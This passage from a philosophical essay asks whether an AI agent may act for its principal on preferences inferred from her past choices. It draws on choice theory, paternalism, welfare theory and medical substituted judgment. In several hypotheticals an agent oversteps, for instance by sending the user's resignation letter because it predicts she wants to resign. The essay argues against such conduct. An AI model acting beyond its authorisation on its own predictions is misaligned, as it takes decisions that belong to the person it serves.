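In their later paper *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) start from recorded choices and point out that a ranking built from these covers only the options in those choices. An economist can use the ranking for a new menu of old options, but not for an option the person has never faced, unless he adds some way of extrapolating. In a short summary of the paper, they call fitting a ranking to past choices "postdicting".

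Varian's forecasts of coffee and tea orders avoided this problem because every new order contained the same two goods in different amounts. A coach is a different good from a train, but it shares some of the train's properties, and Dietrich and List build their theory on such properties.

They suppose that a person notices only some of an option's properties. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low-fat and fruity, pay no attention to how sustainable it is, and have no interest in whether its label has an odd number of letters. To explain her choices, the theory needs to know which properties move her in each context and how she ranks bundles of those properties. Dietrich and List prove that such an explanation exists if and only if her choices meet two conditions:

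- When two options on a menu have the same properties, she is willing to choose both or neither.
- Take any bundle of properties on a menu. If, for each bundle on that menu, she has chosen the first one somewhere when the other was available, she is willing to choose the first one here.

The second condition resembles the consistency axioms for ordinary rankings, but it applies to bundles of properties. A new option can have the same bundle as an earlier one.

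Suppose the agent has somehow learned that Ana cares only about having a desk. For her, the old choice between the train and the flight was a choice between having a desk and not having one. The new choice between the coach and the better-equipped flight is the same, so the agent can predict that she will fly. If she cares only about staying on the ground, the agent can predict by the same reasoning that she will take the coach.

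The prediction fails if Ana has two reasons for taking the train. Suppose she fears flying and also needs a desk. On her old trips, each option gave her both advantages or neither, but the new trip makes her give one up for the other. Her past train tickets don't show which she would choose, however many she has bought, because she has never had to make that choice.

Even if a single reason explains Ana's past choices, the prediction is safe only if that reason still matters to her in the new situation. Dietrich and List warn that a small or unrepresentative record can miss something that affects a person's choices. If nobody has seen a person choose when luxury goods were available, we can't know whether their presence would change what she cares about. Ana's record consists of business trips, and she may want quite different things from a holiday.

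The agent still has to find out Ana's reasons, and even a long record of her choices can be useless for this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who picks coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. As long as the cups stay the same, the person's choices fit a love of red cups just as well. A choice involving coffee in a blue cup would help distinguish the two explanations. Similarly, every train on Ana's old routes combined a desk with low emissions and no flying. To learn more about her reasons, the agent needs a trip where these features don't all occur together, such as one where the train has no desks.

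### When the menu changes what a choice means

So far Ana's reasons have concerned the options themselves, but other reasons depend on what else is available. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

His best-known case is a dinner guest who, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. An agent that checked these choices against the axioms of revealed preference would find a contradiction, because adding the large slice reverses his choice between small and medium. But he is following the same rule both times, and anyone who knows the rule can predict his choice among slices of any size.

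A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's cases, someone would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but he goes home when the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He likes tea as much as before, but he thinks differently of the acquaintance after the offer of cocaine.

Sen (1997) observes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may also depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads him to the most comfortable chair, but would not take it himself. An AI agent chooses for its principal, so the record of what he picked for himself may be misleading. If the polite guest's agent orders cake to his home, there is nobody to be rude to, and he may well want the largest slice. If the agent picks a slice for him at a dinner where everybody knows whose agent it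 is, choosing the largest is presumably as rude as if he had taken it himself.

Sen adds that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. Ana had to get to her meetings, so one of her five tickets may show only that she ran out of time to compare options.

Someone following good manners can look much like someone forgetting them to an observer who sees only their choices. Dietrich and List adapt Sen's dinner party example to a basket of fruit. Pauline likes big fruit but will not take the last of any kind. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana she takes an apple, and if the host adds another big banana, she takes a banana. William behaves as she does until the host adds a chocolate-covered pear, whose smell makes him forget his manners and take the only banana. Both change their choice when the host adds a piece of fruit, and no ordinary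 ranking of fruit fits either person's choices.

An agent might reasonably want to respect Pauline's politeness and disregard the effect chocolate has on William. It cannot tell these cases apart from choices alone, because Dietrich and List prove that one can always redescribe a person whose motives shift as someone with constant motives who cares about the context. William would then have a constant policy of being polite except near chocolate. Few people would believe this description, but it fits everything he does, and it can lead to different predictions than the shifting-motives description about baskets he has not yet seen.

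### Choosing only what one can justify

Some people have preferences they would rather not be seen acting on. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (Ridout, 2021) models a chooser who has her own preference and a set of preferences she considers acceptable to act on, called justifications. An option is justifiable if at least one justification ranks it highest on the menu. The chooser takes the justifiable option she likes best, and she can use a different justification each time.

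In Ridout's main example, someone is deciding where to watch a film. Some rooms are empty, and a physically disabled stranger is already sitting in another.

| Rooms available | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Film A alone, film B alone | Film A alone |
| Film B alone, film A with the stranger | Film B alone |
| Film A alone, film A with the stranger | Film A with the stranger |
| All three | Film B alone |

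The first three choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. But they make sense if she wants to avoid the stranger and won't do so without an excuse. When the films differ, she can claim to prefer the one in the empty room. When both rooms show film A, she has no excuse, so she joins the stranger.

An agent that saw only the choice in the second row would probably conclude that she likes film B. If film B moved to the stranger's room and film A to the empty one, the agent would book her the wrong seat.

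Ridout's model infers a single ranking from all four choices, with film A alone first, film B alone second and film A with the stranger last. It also shows that the moviegoer can't justify choosing film A alone over film A with the stranger. An earlier model by Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni fits the same choices but establishes only that she prefers film A to film B, so she might still prefer to sit with the stranger. Ridout's model can infer more because it makes a stronger assumption, that every justification is a complete and consistent ranking of the options.

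Even then, the four choices have more than one possible explanation. Ridout describes the recovered preference as prejudiced, but someone who dislikes sharing a room with any stranger, and feels free to act on that dislike unless the stranger is disabled, would make the same choices. To tell which explanation is right, an observer would need to see what she chooses when the stranger has no disability. The four choices also can't establish exactly which preferences she considers acceptable. They identify some choices that she must consider unjustifiable, but many different sets of justifications would rule those out.

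If her choices never form a cycle, they reveal even less. She may be choosing what she likes, or she may be following one respectable preference every time while wanting the opposite. Ridout proposes attributing choices to preference as far as the data allow, and shows that exactly one ranking does this for any record that fits the model. This is a sensible way to avoid needless suspicion, but it is an assumption the analyst brings to the data, and an analyst who relies on it would not detect someone who always hides what she wants.

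People may also hide more from an agent than from a stranger. Ridout notes that experimental subjects who expect one observer to review all their choices may avoid inconsistencies that would reveal what they are hiding. A personal agent with a complete log is such an observer. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking each person to choose only once, but then they learn about the group rather than each individual. The film example comes from a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, and Ridout's table shows the most common choice in each situation. A mixture of people with different ordinary tastes could have produced the same data.

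Excuses can also distort an agent's estimate of how much risk someone likes. In another of Ridout's examples, loosely based on an experiment by Exley, a person can choose among three payments:

- a 50% chance of $10 for herself
- $6 for a charity, for certain
- a 25% chance of $24 for the charity

She doesn't care much about the charity but wants to avoid looking selfish. When the alternative is the certain donation, she takes the gamble that pays her and can say that she enjoys risk. When the alternative is the risky donation, she takes her own gamble again and can say that she prefers better odds. When all three are available, neither excuse works, because someone who enjoys risk would give the charity the 25% chance and a cautious person would give it the $6. So she may donate. An agent that measured her attitude to risk from the first two choices would get two opposite answers, and neither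 would have much to do with her wish for the money.

### Describing the options more finely

Defenders of plain rankings can reply that, in most of these cases, the ranking failed because the options were described too crudely. With fuller descriptions, the polite guest ranks "a medium slice when there is a larger one" above "a medium slice when it is the largest", and Ana may rank "train with a desk" above "flight without a desk". They can argue that once the descriptions include everything that matters to the person, the agent doesn't also need to know her reasons.

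Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, shows why economists need descriptions like these. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though she has both in the house each day. Her flatmate knows that she prefers the taste of coffee, but that on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. If he models her options as "coffee" and "tea", her choices contradict each other. He has to add the meeting and the caffeine to remove the contradiction. He will probably have to add more to cover other mornings, such as how nice the coffee is, whether they are running out of milk, whether she is in a hurry, and whether a tea drinker she hopes to impress is present.

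This works, but each new detail makes the same choice less likely to come up twice. Ten yes-or-no details distinguish 1,024 kinds of journey. If Ana travelled twice a month for forty years, she would make 960 trips, too few to see each kind once. A ranking of options described this finely would be accurate about her past choices but almost useless for her next trip.

Dietrich and List consider the extreme case, in which the description of an option includes the whole menu and the occasion on which the person met it. Every option then occurs exactly once, so no two choices can conflict, and some ranking fits any behaviour, including choices made by tossing a coin. Their own theory has the same weakness. If the list of possible reasons includes "being this option on this occasion", the theory can explain any choice, but the explanation amounts to saying that the person preferred that option.

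Coarse descriptions have the opposite fault. Beck imagines an observer who sees Thoma only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice the observer has seen but is wrong on days with a meeting, and the observer has no evidence that would reveal this.

So somebody has to decide which details to include. Dietrich and List compare this to choosing the variables for a regression, where a statistician can include many but not all. They add that ordinary choice theory has always depended on such a decision, which economists make without comment when they list the options. If the agent describes Ana's trips by desks, emissions and flying, and leaves out the colour of the seats, it is already making a hypothesis about her reasons, even if it records the result as a list of options.

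Thoma holds that people's everyday attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee, at least partly explain any attitude they have to a finely described outcome, and that a good explanation of a choice cites those everyday attitudes. She therefore doesn't offer fine descriptions as a substitute for reasons. To book a trip unlike earlier ones, an agent needs to know the attitudes that carry over from one trip to another, and the ranking itself doesn't include them.

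### How far to trust the reasons people give

One way to learn Ana's reasons is to ask her. Dietrich and List count verbal reports as legitimate evidence, especially where several explanations fit the same choices. But people can be wrong about why they chose something, even when they are completely confident.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right by a wide margin. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it might have mattered.

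In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have.

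Neither experiment is much like Ana's case. Shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair of stockings, and the faces belonged to strangers whom people had seen for a few seconds. Someone who has turned down cheaper flights five times probably knows whether flying frightens her. Dietrich and List suggest that people may have better access to the properties they care about than to whatever in the situation made them care, which fits the stocking experiment well. On that view, Ana's report that she wanted a desk deserves more trust than her assurance that the order of the search results had no effect on her.

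Reports can also mislead when people know their reasons. Dietrich and List describe people who answer criticism by citing respectable reasons that would have justified the choice but did not motivate it. The filmgoer would presumably say she had been looking forward to film B. Ana might find it easier to tell her agent, or an employer who can read its logs, that she cares about the climate than that she is afraid of planes.

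An agent can guard against some of this by asking about cases where the possible reasons would lead to different choices. If it asks Ana why she takes the train, she may make up a story. It can instead ask whether she would take a coach with no desk or fly and have one, which is the choice it has to make for her. Her answer is still only a stated preference. But if she says that emissions are what matter to her and then picks the hired car over the low-emission flight, the agent learns before buying a ticket that her explanation was at best incomplete.

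## Whether a ranking without reasons gives authority to act

Suppose Ana's agent has overcome all of these problems. It knows that she ranks the train above every other option for next week's trip, but not why. Her reasons would have helped it predict her choice, but it has predicted correctly without them. This doesn't settle whether it may buy the ticket.

An argument that it may goes like this:

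1. Ana ranks the train above every other option she has for this trip.
2. Her ranking is settled and her own.
3. An agent may do for a person whatever she ranks first.
4. So the agent may book the train.

The first two statements are about Ana, so her agent can collect evidence for them. The permission premise, which says that an agent may do whatever a person ranks first, is a moral claim.

The permission premise is false if taken literally, because Ana's top-ranked plan might be one in which her agent pays for her seat with a stranger's credit card. Defenders of the premise therefore have to restrict it, and the restriction they need depends on why they think her ranking matters.

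### Preference and welfare

Perhaps the agent may book the train because Ana will be better off if it does. The most direct way to link her ranking to her welfare is to say that her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, which Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, calls a desire theory. If Ana's friends secretly despised her and hid it perfectly, she would feel as happy as if they liked her, but most people would say her life was worse. Unlike a theory based only on pleasant experiences, a desire theory can explain this, because Ana wants real friends.

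The simplest desire theory is too broad because it counts every desire. Scanlon points out that someone may have a desire about what a distant star is made of, or about whether blue was Napoleon's favourite colour. It would be odd to say that her life goes better if the facts match her desire. Defenders usually respond by counting only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she fully understood their objects and reasoned without error. This probably excludes the desire about Napoleon. But Scanlon also imagines admiring a woman he has no connection with and wanting her struggles to end in success. Knowing more about her might strengthen this desire, yet his own life would go no better if she succeeded.

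Restricting the theory to informed desires also makes Ana's tickets weaker evidence, since some of them may rest on a mistake.

Scanlon's deeper objection is that a desire hardly ever gives a person a reason to act. If Ana wants to learn French, her reason is whatever would be good about speaking it, and her desire is a response to that. If he is right, an agent that has only her ranking can infer that she sees something worthwhile in the train, but not what it is.

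Desire theories still have defenders. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* responds to recent critics in economics and the philosophy of science, and holds that welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. Even if this is correct, it shows only that the train ticket would be good for Ana. The permission premise also needs a rule that anyone may do for a person whatever is good for her, which is hard to accept. For example, a neighbour who knows exactly which blue Ana would choose for her kitchen would not be permitted to let himself in and paint it.

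Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, think preferences are reliable evidence of welfare when people are looking after their own interests and judge them reasonably well. They deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, since people care about more than their own interests and sometimes prefer what is worse for them because of a false belief. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, calls the evidence preferences give about welfare the best reason for public policy to respond to them.

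Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions that must hold before a choice can count as evidence of this kind:

- The person has true beliefs about her options. Someone who doesn't know that her drink contains arsenic may choose to drink it.
- She is a competent judge of what is good for her. Someone in great emotional distress may not be.
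- She is choosing for her own good. A slightly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger is not, and neither is a smoker who knows she should quit but lacks the willpower.

Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, to tell when these conditions hold without a full theory of welfare. Hersch objects that the same platitudes can support other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction, so they give preferences no special standing. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also thinks more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available. If Ana keeps taking the train but gives every journey two stars, her agent has two kinds of evidence about what is good for her, and the evidential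 view does not require it to act on her ticket purchases rather than her ratings.

The larger problem with this view is that it protects Ana's choices only while she is a good source of information about herself. Hausman, writing about public policy, accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. The same principle would be alarming in a personal agent, because an agent that knew better than Ana what was good for her would have little reason to do as she wished.

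### Choosing against one's own welfare

People sometimes deliberately choose what is worse for them, as Sen pointed out in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". His point depends on separating self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). Commitment, Sen writes, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because your own welfare is involved. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you are acting from commitment.

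Suppose Ana finds trains tiring but takes them because she thinks flying is wrong. Her five tickets then predict her choices well, but they are a poor guide to what she enjoys. If her sister asks the agent to arrange a journey as a birthday treat and it relies on the tickets, it will book a train trip that Ana would find tiring.

Sen complained that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to describe her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in the passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

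Commitment also makes it hard to base permission on welfare. Suppose Ana gives 50 a month to famine relief because she thinks she ought to. If she tells her agent to send the money, the agent surely may, but not because the payment is good for her. A more natural explanation is that the money is hers and she gave the instruction. A desire theorist can insist that the payment is good for her because she wants to make it, but then it is hard to see how anyone could ever make a sacrifice.

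### Whose decision it is

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes a patient called Bob who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. The operation to insert it has minimal risks and substantial benefits. Bob understands this but doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. His doctor must not operate. She can try to change his mind, but he doesn't have to convince her that his reasons are good, because the decision is his.

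Suppose the doctor tells Bob that she has decided against the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he could still fairly object, "It was not your decision to make!" Groll says the doctor treated Bob's will as substantially decisive. She counted his wish as one part of what was good for him, and it happened to outweigh the rest. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, which means letting his refusal settle the matter without weighing what was good for him.

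Substantial decisiveness is appropriate for some people. Groll's other patient, Carl, needs the same tube and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Nobody has ever judged him competent to make such decisions. His surrogate has the authority to decide, and may still decide against surgery purely because Carl is so opposed to it, since forcing it on him could do more harm than good.

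Bob's case gives the permission premise its best support, because it explains why a person doesn't have to give reasons for what she does with her own life. But the support is limited. Bob can refuse the operation, but he can't necessarily demand it, since the doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with Bob's good. The doctor is also deferring to a decision Bob has made, and an agent that acts on a prediction usually has no such decision to defer to.

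### Instructions and predictions

Groll contrasts demands with claims. If you know that a claim is false, hearing someone else assert it gives you no reason to believe it. But a demand can give you a reason to act even if you know that meeting it will do no good.

If Ana tells her agent to book the train, it should do so even if it has excellent evidence that she would have a nicer time on the plane, though it can tell her about that evidence. If the agent only predicts that she would choose the train, the prediction gives it a reason to book the train only to the extent that it is likely to be true, and any new evidence about Ana can weaken that reason.

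Groll also considers people who have not made up their minds. Ernest is in debt, and his friend Sabina secretly pays the debt down. It has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so she is not going against his will, though he would be very upset to find out. Groll still thinks she is being paternalistic, because Ernest has made no decision for her to follow. In another version, Ernest desperately wants Sabina to pay but hasn't got round to asking, and she pays without considering what he wants. He gets his wish by luck, and Groll thinks her attitude is still paternalistic.

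Ana's agent does better than Sabina in one respect, since it has tried hard to work out what Ana wants. But if Ana hasn't yet thought about next week's trip, she hasn't decided to take the train. The agent can treat her predicted choice as a strong reason to buy the ticket, but it is then acting like Carl's surrogate, choosing for someone else based on what that person would like. Doctors and families do this under a standard called substituted judgment when patients can no longer speak for themselves, but Ana still can.

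One could reply that a person's will includes what she would say if asked. Groll worries that a reply of this kind might count too many actions as paternalistic, though his main argument doesn't depend on rejecting it. Another problem for an agent is that what Ana would say depends on when it asks, how it words the question and what it tells her first, so whoever imagines the question has some influence over the answer. If the agent actually asks her, she can also question the options or say that she hasn't decided.

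Still, it would be too strict to say that an agent must never act without an instruction. Groll compares two employers:

- Eleanor asks her staff whether to ban trans fats from the canteen. They are unanimously against it, without any particularly good reasons, and she brings in the ban for the sake of their health.
- Zella's staff petition for the same ban because they think it will be good for them. She agrees and brings it in, though she doesn't think she needs their permission.

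Neither employer treats her staff's will as structurally decisive, but only Eleanor seems to have done wrong. For Groll, the difference is that Eleanor acts partly because she expects her staff to judge badly, while Zella does not. He thinks this also explains why unasked-for help, such as a gift, is often acceptable.

By this test, a company can more easily justify an agent that buys Ana's usual coffee to save her the trouble than one that buys it without asking because customers tend to choose badly. Saving people trouble probably justifies many small favours. But Zella's staff asked for the ban, so her case is weaker support for an agent whose principal has said nothing.

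### When other people are affected

Bob's refusal concerns his own body, and nobody else has to give up anything important. But much of what an agent does can require other people to give up something important. Suppose a storm has stopped the trains and one seat is left on the last coach. Ana's agent wants it for her, and another agent wants it for a man who has a hospital appointment. Both passengers rank the seat first. If the agents could report only rankings, there would be no basis for deciding who should get it.

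Knowing how strongly each passenger wants the seat might not settle it either. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes subjective standards, which compare people's claims solely by their preferences, from objective standards, which do not. He argues that subjective standards conflict sharply with our intuitions about which claims are urgent. In his example, someone would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. This does not make his claim to others' help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

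Ana may have looked forward to a concert for a year and be willing to pay more for the seat than the man can, but he may still have the better claim. To establish that, his agent has to say why he needs the seat, and Ana's agent has to be able to compare his reason with hers.

In his later lecture, Scanlon adds that the measures of welfare used in moral argument depend on what people can claim from one another, and so leave out much of what makes a life good. John Rawls, for example, proposed comparing people's shares of goods such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect. Two people could have equal shares while one was much happier. So Ana's agent may need quite different facts to argue for her seat than to choose a journey she will like.

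Scanlon has doubts about objective standards too. In the 1975 paper, he says the reasons for using them seem inconclusive and possibly circular, and he discusses the problems of constructing one. An agent can't rank every human purpose by urgency, but it can still see that a hospital appointment usually matters more than a concert. Reasons also matter for smaller requests. If an agent asks Ana's colleague to move a meeting, the colleague can reasonably want to know why, and hearing that Ana ranks Thursday first doesn't explain much.

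When Ana buys coffee from a well-stocked shop, nobody else has a competing claim to it, so her agent can act without knowing her reasons.

### Interests, values and the role of an assistant

Gabriel asks what an AI system should follow, and considers instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He finds three problems with revealed preferences that remain even if the system infers them correctly:

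- People prefer some things that harm them, for instance because they are addicted or don't know the consequences.
- People have preferences about how others behave, and some want others to suffer.
- People adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who has had few opportunities may want less because she has come to believe that she can't expect more.

People adapt their preferences to their circumstances, which makes it doubtful whether a ranking is a person's own. Suppose Ana was poor for ten years, always took the coach, and came to think of trains as something for other people. If her agent keeps booking coaches after she gets a well-paid job, it is acting on a preference she formed because she was poor. But she may also have grown to like coaches, and her bookings would be the same in either case.

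The alternatives also have problems. An agent could follow the preferences Ana would have if she were rational and informed, but Gabriel points out that someone can be fully informed and still want to harm herself or others. An agent that followed her interests would not help her to harm herself, but stealing might serve her interests, and the agent is not entitled to steal. Gabriel concludes that AI systems should follow principles that can let a person direct them within limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Such a principle would restrict the permission premise for Ana's agent without abandoning it.

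Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an AI assistant should follow the norms of its role, and learn its principal's preferences to do this well. Their ideal assistant admits when it is uncertain what its principal wants, and does not assume that her preferences in one context apply in another. It understands that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It may refuse if she asks it to directly harm someone.

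They also argue that developers already train models on norms more than they realise. People who compare two chatbot responses usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, and may not want either for themselves.

Human assistants also get much of their authority from their role. A secretary who knows that his boss prefers trains may book her a train ticket, because booking travel is his job, but he may not sell her car just because he has an equally good guess that she wants it sold. Norms of this kind can give an assistant the permission that a ranking doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in these norms to negotiate and agree on them. Until that happens, developers will have a great deal of influence over what counts as good assistance.

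Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that researchers confuse values with preferences. Of the 94 papers they read on aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 3% gave what Smart, Ahmed and colleagues call a thick account, which describes values within the society of the people who hold them.

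The way the researchers chose the papers partly explains why most of them used preferences. They began with four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and then collected papers that cited those four. The researchers were also the annotators, and they agreed only 53% of the time on whether an account was thick or thin. The figure for preferences is more reliable, since they agreed on that question about 86% of the time.

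The distinction between values and preferences matters to an agent because a person can use her values to criticise her own preferences. Ana may think it important to visit her father and yet prefer, every weekend, to stay at home. An agent that learned only from her weekend choices would stop suggesting the visit, even though she might want it to continue.

### The danger of paternalism

Defenders of preferences have a good reply. Somebody has to decide whether Ana takes the train, and if the agent follows her preferences, the decision is her own, even if it is a mistake. Every alternative gives part of the decision to somebody else. If the agent promotes her welfare, its developers have to decide what is good for her. If it acts only on preferences that have good reasons behind them, something has to assess her reasons, and she has to justify herself to a machine before she can get a ticket,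 even though Bob did not have to justify himself to his doctor.

They can add that waiting for permission may also harm her. If she certainly wanted the last seat and it sells while the agent waits, she may not feel that the agent has respected her.

This is a strong argument against overriding Ana's ranking. Her agent should not book the flight just because its developers think flying would be better for her. But the argument gives weaker support for letting the agent book the train without asking, because asking her would not replace her judgement with anyone else's. Following her preferences also doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids paternalism. Bob's doctor did what he preferred and still treated him badly, because she thought the decision was hers to make.

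So the reply works best when the agent can't reach Ana in time, or when answering the question would trouble her more than a mistake would.

### When there is no ranking to find

The argument for booking the train also assumes that Ana has a settled ranking, but in some decisions she may not have one. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses hard choices, in which the best options are "on a par". The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this term for options that are comparable and similar in value, but so different in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher.

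A small improvement to one option can help distinguish parity from a tie. If Ana is indifferent between two brands of coffee, a 5% discount on one should settle her choice. But if she is torn between medicine and philosophy, 5% more pay in medicine may leave her just as torn.

On Chang's account, the person choosing can commit to one option by putting her will behind something about it, such as becoming a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. That commitment gives her a new reason to choose the option. Or she can drift, which means picking an option without making such a commitment.

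Villiger points out that choice data can't show whether someone prefers one option, is indifferent, or finds the two on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. If tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis, she will choose tennis next time too, as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis without committing, she may play football the following week, as someone indifferent might. An agent that overlooks this may make a decision she should have made herself. Until she commits, she also has no ranking for the agent to predict.

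Villiger thinks that Ana could still talk a hard choice through with a chatbot, and even adopt a reason from something it wrote, as long as she recognises it as a reason and makes it her own. It would be inappropriate for her to ask the chatbot what to do and just follow its answer. If she only wants to drift, though, she can use the chatbot as she would a coin toss.

Not everyone agrees that options can be on a par. Villiger lists three other explanations of hard choices: people don't know enough about the options, words such as "better" are vague, or some values can't be compared. If ignorance is the problem, Ana's agent may be able to find the missing information, but more information won't settle a choice between options that really are on a par. Whichever explanation is right, Ana has not already ranked the options herself.

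Villiger briefly suggests programming AI systems to flag a possible case of parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither dominates the other, and the data fit several explanations equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that in a hard choice, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better.

Other choices are difficult because a person can't know in advance what an outcome would be worth to her. Becoming a parent is the usual example, and it may also change what she values. Villiger argues that AI can't supply this knowledge, so an agent's confidence that Ana would want children would not settle whether she should have them.

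### A grocery order and a resignation

An agent can sometimes act on a bare ranking. The conditions that matter most are easiest to see by comparing a purchase that Ana makes every month with a decision that she may make only once:

| Condition | Her usual coffee | Resigning from her job |
|---|---|---|
| She has a settled ranking that covers this case | She has bought the same coffee every month for a year | She has never faced this choice, and staying and leaving may be on a par |
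| Nobody else has a claim that she would have to answer | The shop has plenty | Her family may depend on her salary |
| She has authorised the agent to act on predictions about such things | She told it to keep the kitchen stocked | She told it only to manage her e-mail |
| She can live with a mistake or undo it | She can return the coffee or drink it later | Her employer may not take her back |

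The coffee order meets all four conditions, and the agent doesn't need to know why Ana likes that coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize preference matching but accept that it can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. By telling the agent to keep the kitchen stocked, Ana also asked it to predict what she will want. Without that instruction, buying an extra packet would be a minor, forgivable overstep. But if her doctor has just told her to cut down on caffeine, last year's orders no longer show what she wants, and the agent should ask.

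Suppose that Ana complains about her manager in every other e-mail and has an offer of a better job. Her agent estimates a 97% chance that she will resign. It should not send her resignation letter, even if the estimate rises to 99.9%. Even if she was about to resign, sending it would take away her last chance to reconsider, and she could object, as Bob did, that the decision was not the agent's to make.

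Ana could give the agent a kind of permission by telling it to resign for her as soon as it was sure she would want to. But if staying and leaving are on a par, she has no preference for the agent to be sure of until she commits to one.

An ordinary instruction avoids this problem. If Ana writes the letter herself and tells the agent to send it at nine on Friday, the agent may do so without knowing why she is leaving, and even if it predicts that she will regret it. It could reasonably check with her that morning that she still wants the letter sent.

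## Predicting what incapacitated patients would choose

Ana's agent can ask her if it isn't sure whether to send her resignation letter, but doctors and families often have to decide for someone who can't answer. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a married woman of 26 who collapses at home in cardiac arrest. Doctors save her life, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

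Medical ethicists have argued in unusual detail about when one person may act on a guess about what another would choose, because such cases arise so often.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for a surrogate, the person who decides on a patient's behalf. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would want in these circumstances if she were able to decide. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be good for her.

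On the usual legal view, a surrogate first follows the patient's advance directive, meaning instructions she wrote while she was competent. If she didn't leave one, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, based on what she decided and valued in the past. The surrogate relies on best interests only if the patient was never able to make such decisions or nobody knows her values.

The two standards often lead to the same decision, because much of what is good for a person is succeeding at what she cares about. They lead to different decisions when someone would choose against her own good. Bob, the stroke patient who refused a feeding tube, was competent, so his doctor had to accept his refusal. If he had lost consciousness before anyone asked him, substituted judgment would still have ruled out the tube, while best interests would probably have favoured it.

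*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. A better prediction helps answer only the counterfactual question.

The question of what a patient would choose if she were competent is less clear than it looks. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, point out that competence comes in degrees, and that the question doesn't specify how competent the imagined patient is or which values she has. Suppose a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, think a surrogate should look past that fear and choose the treatment that fits her deeper values.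 This seems right, but it means that even a perfect forecast of what she would have said is not quite what the surrogate needs, because someone still has to separate her fears from her values, and her record of refusals doesn't show which is which.

### A decision that nobody made

Most defenders of substituted judgment say that it protects the patient's right to make her own decisions. Broström and Johansson doubt this. They go through the usual reasons for letting people decide for themselves, and argue that these do not carry over to a decision the patient only would have made:

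- Deciding for oneself often feels good. A patient in a vegetative state feels nothing, and a confused patient's feelings depend on what she wants now.
- Children learn to run their own lives by making choices. Nobody expects S to learn anything from her surrogate's decision.
- People tend to know their own interests best. The surrogate doesn't have the patient's knowledge and must guess what she would have done with it.
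- People who decide for themselves are responsible for the result. Nobody becomes responsible for a decision just because she would have made it.
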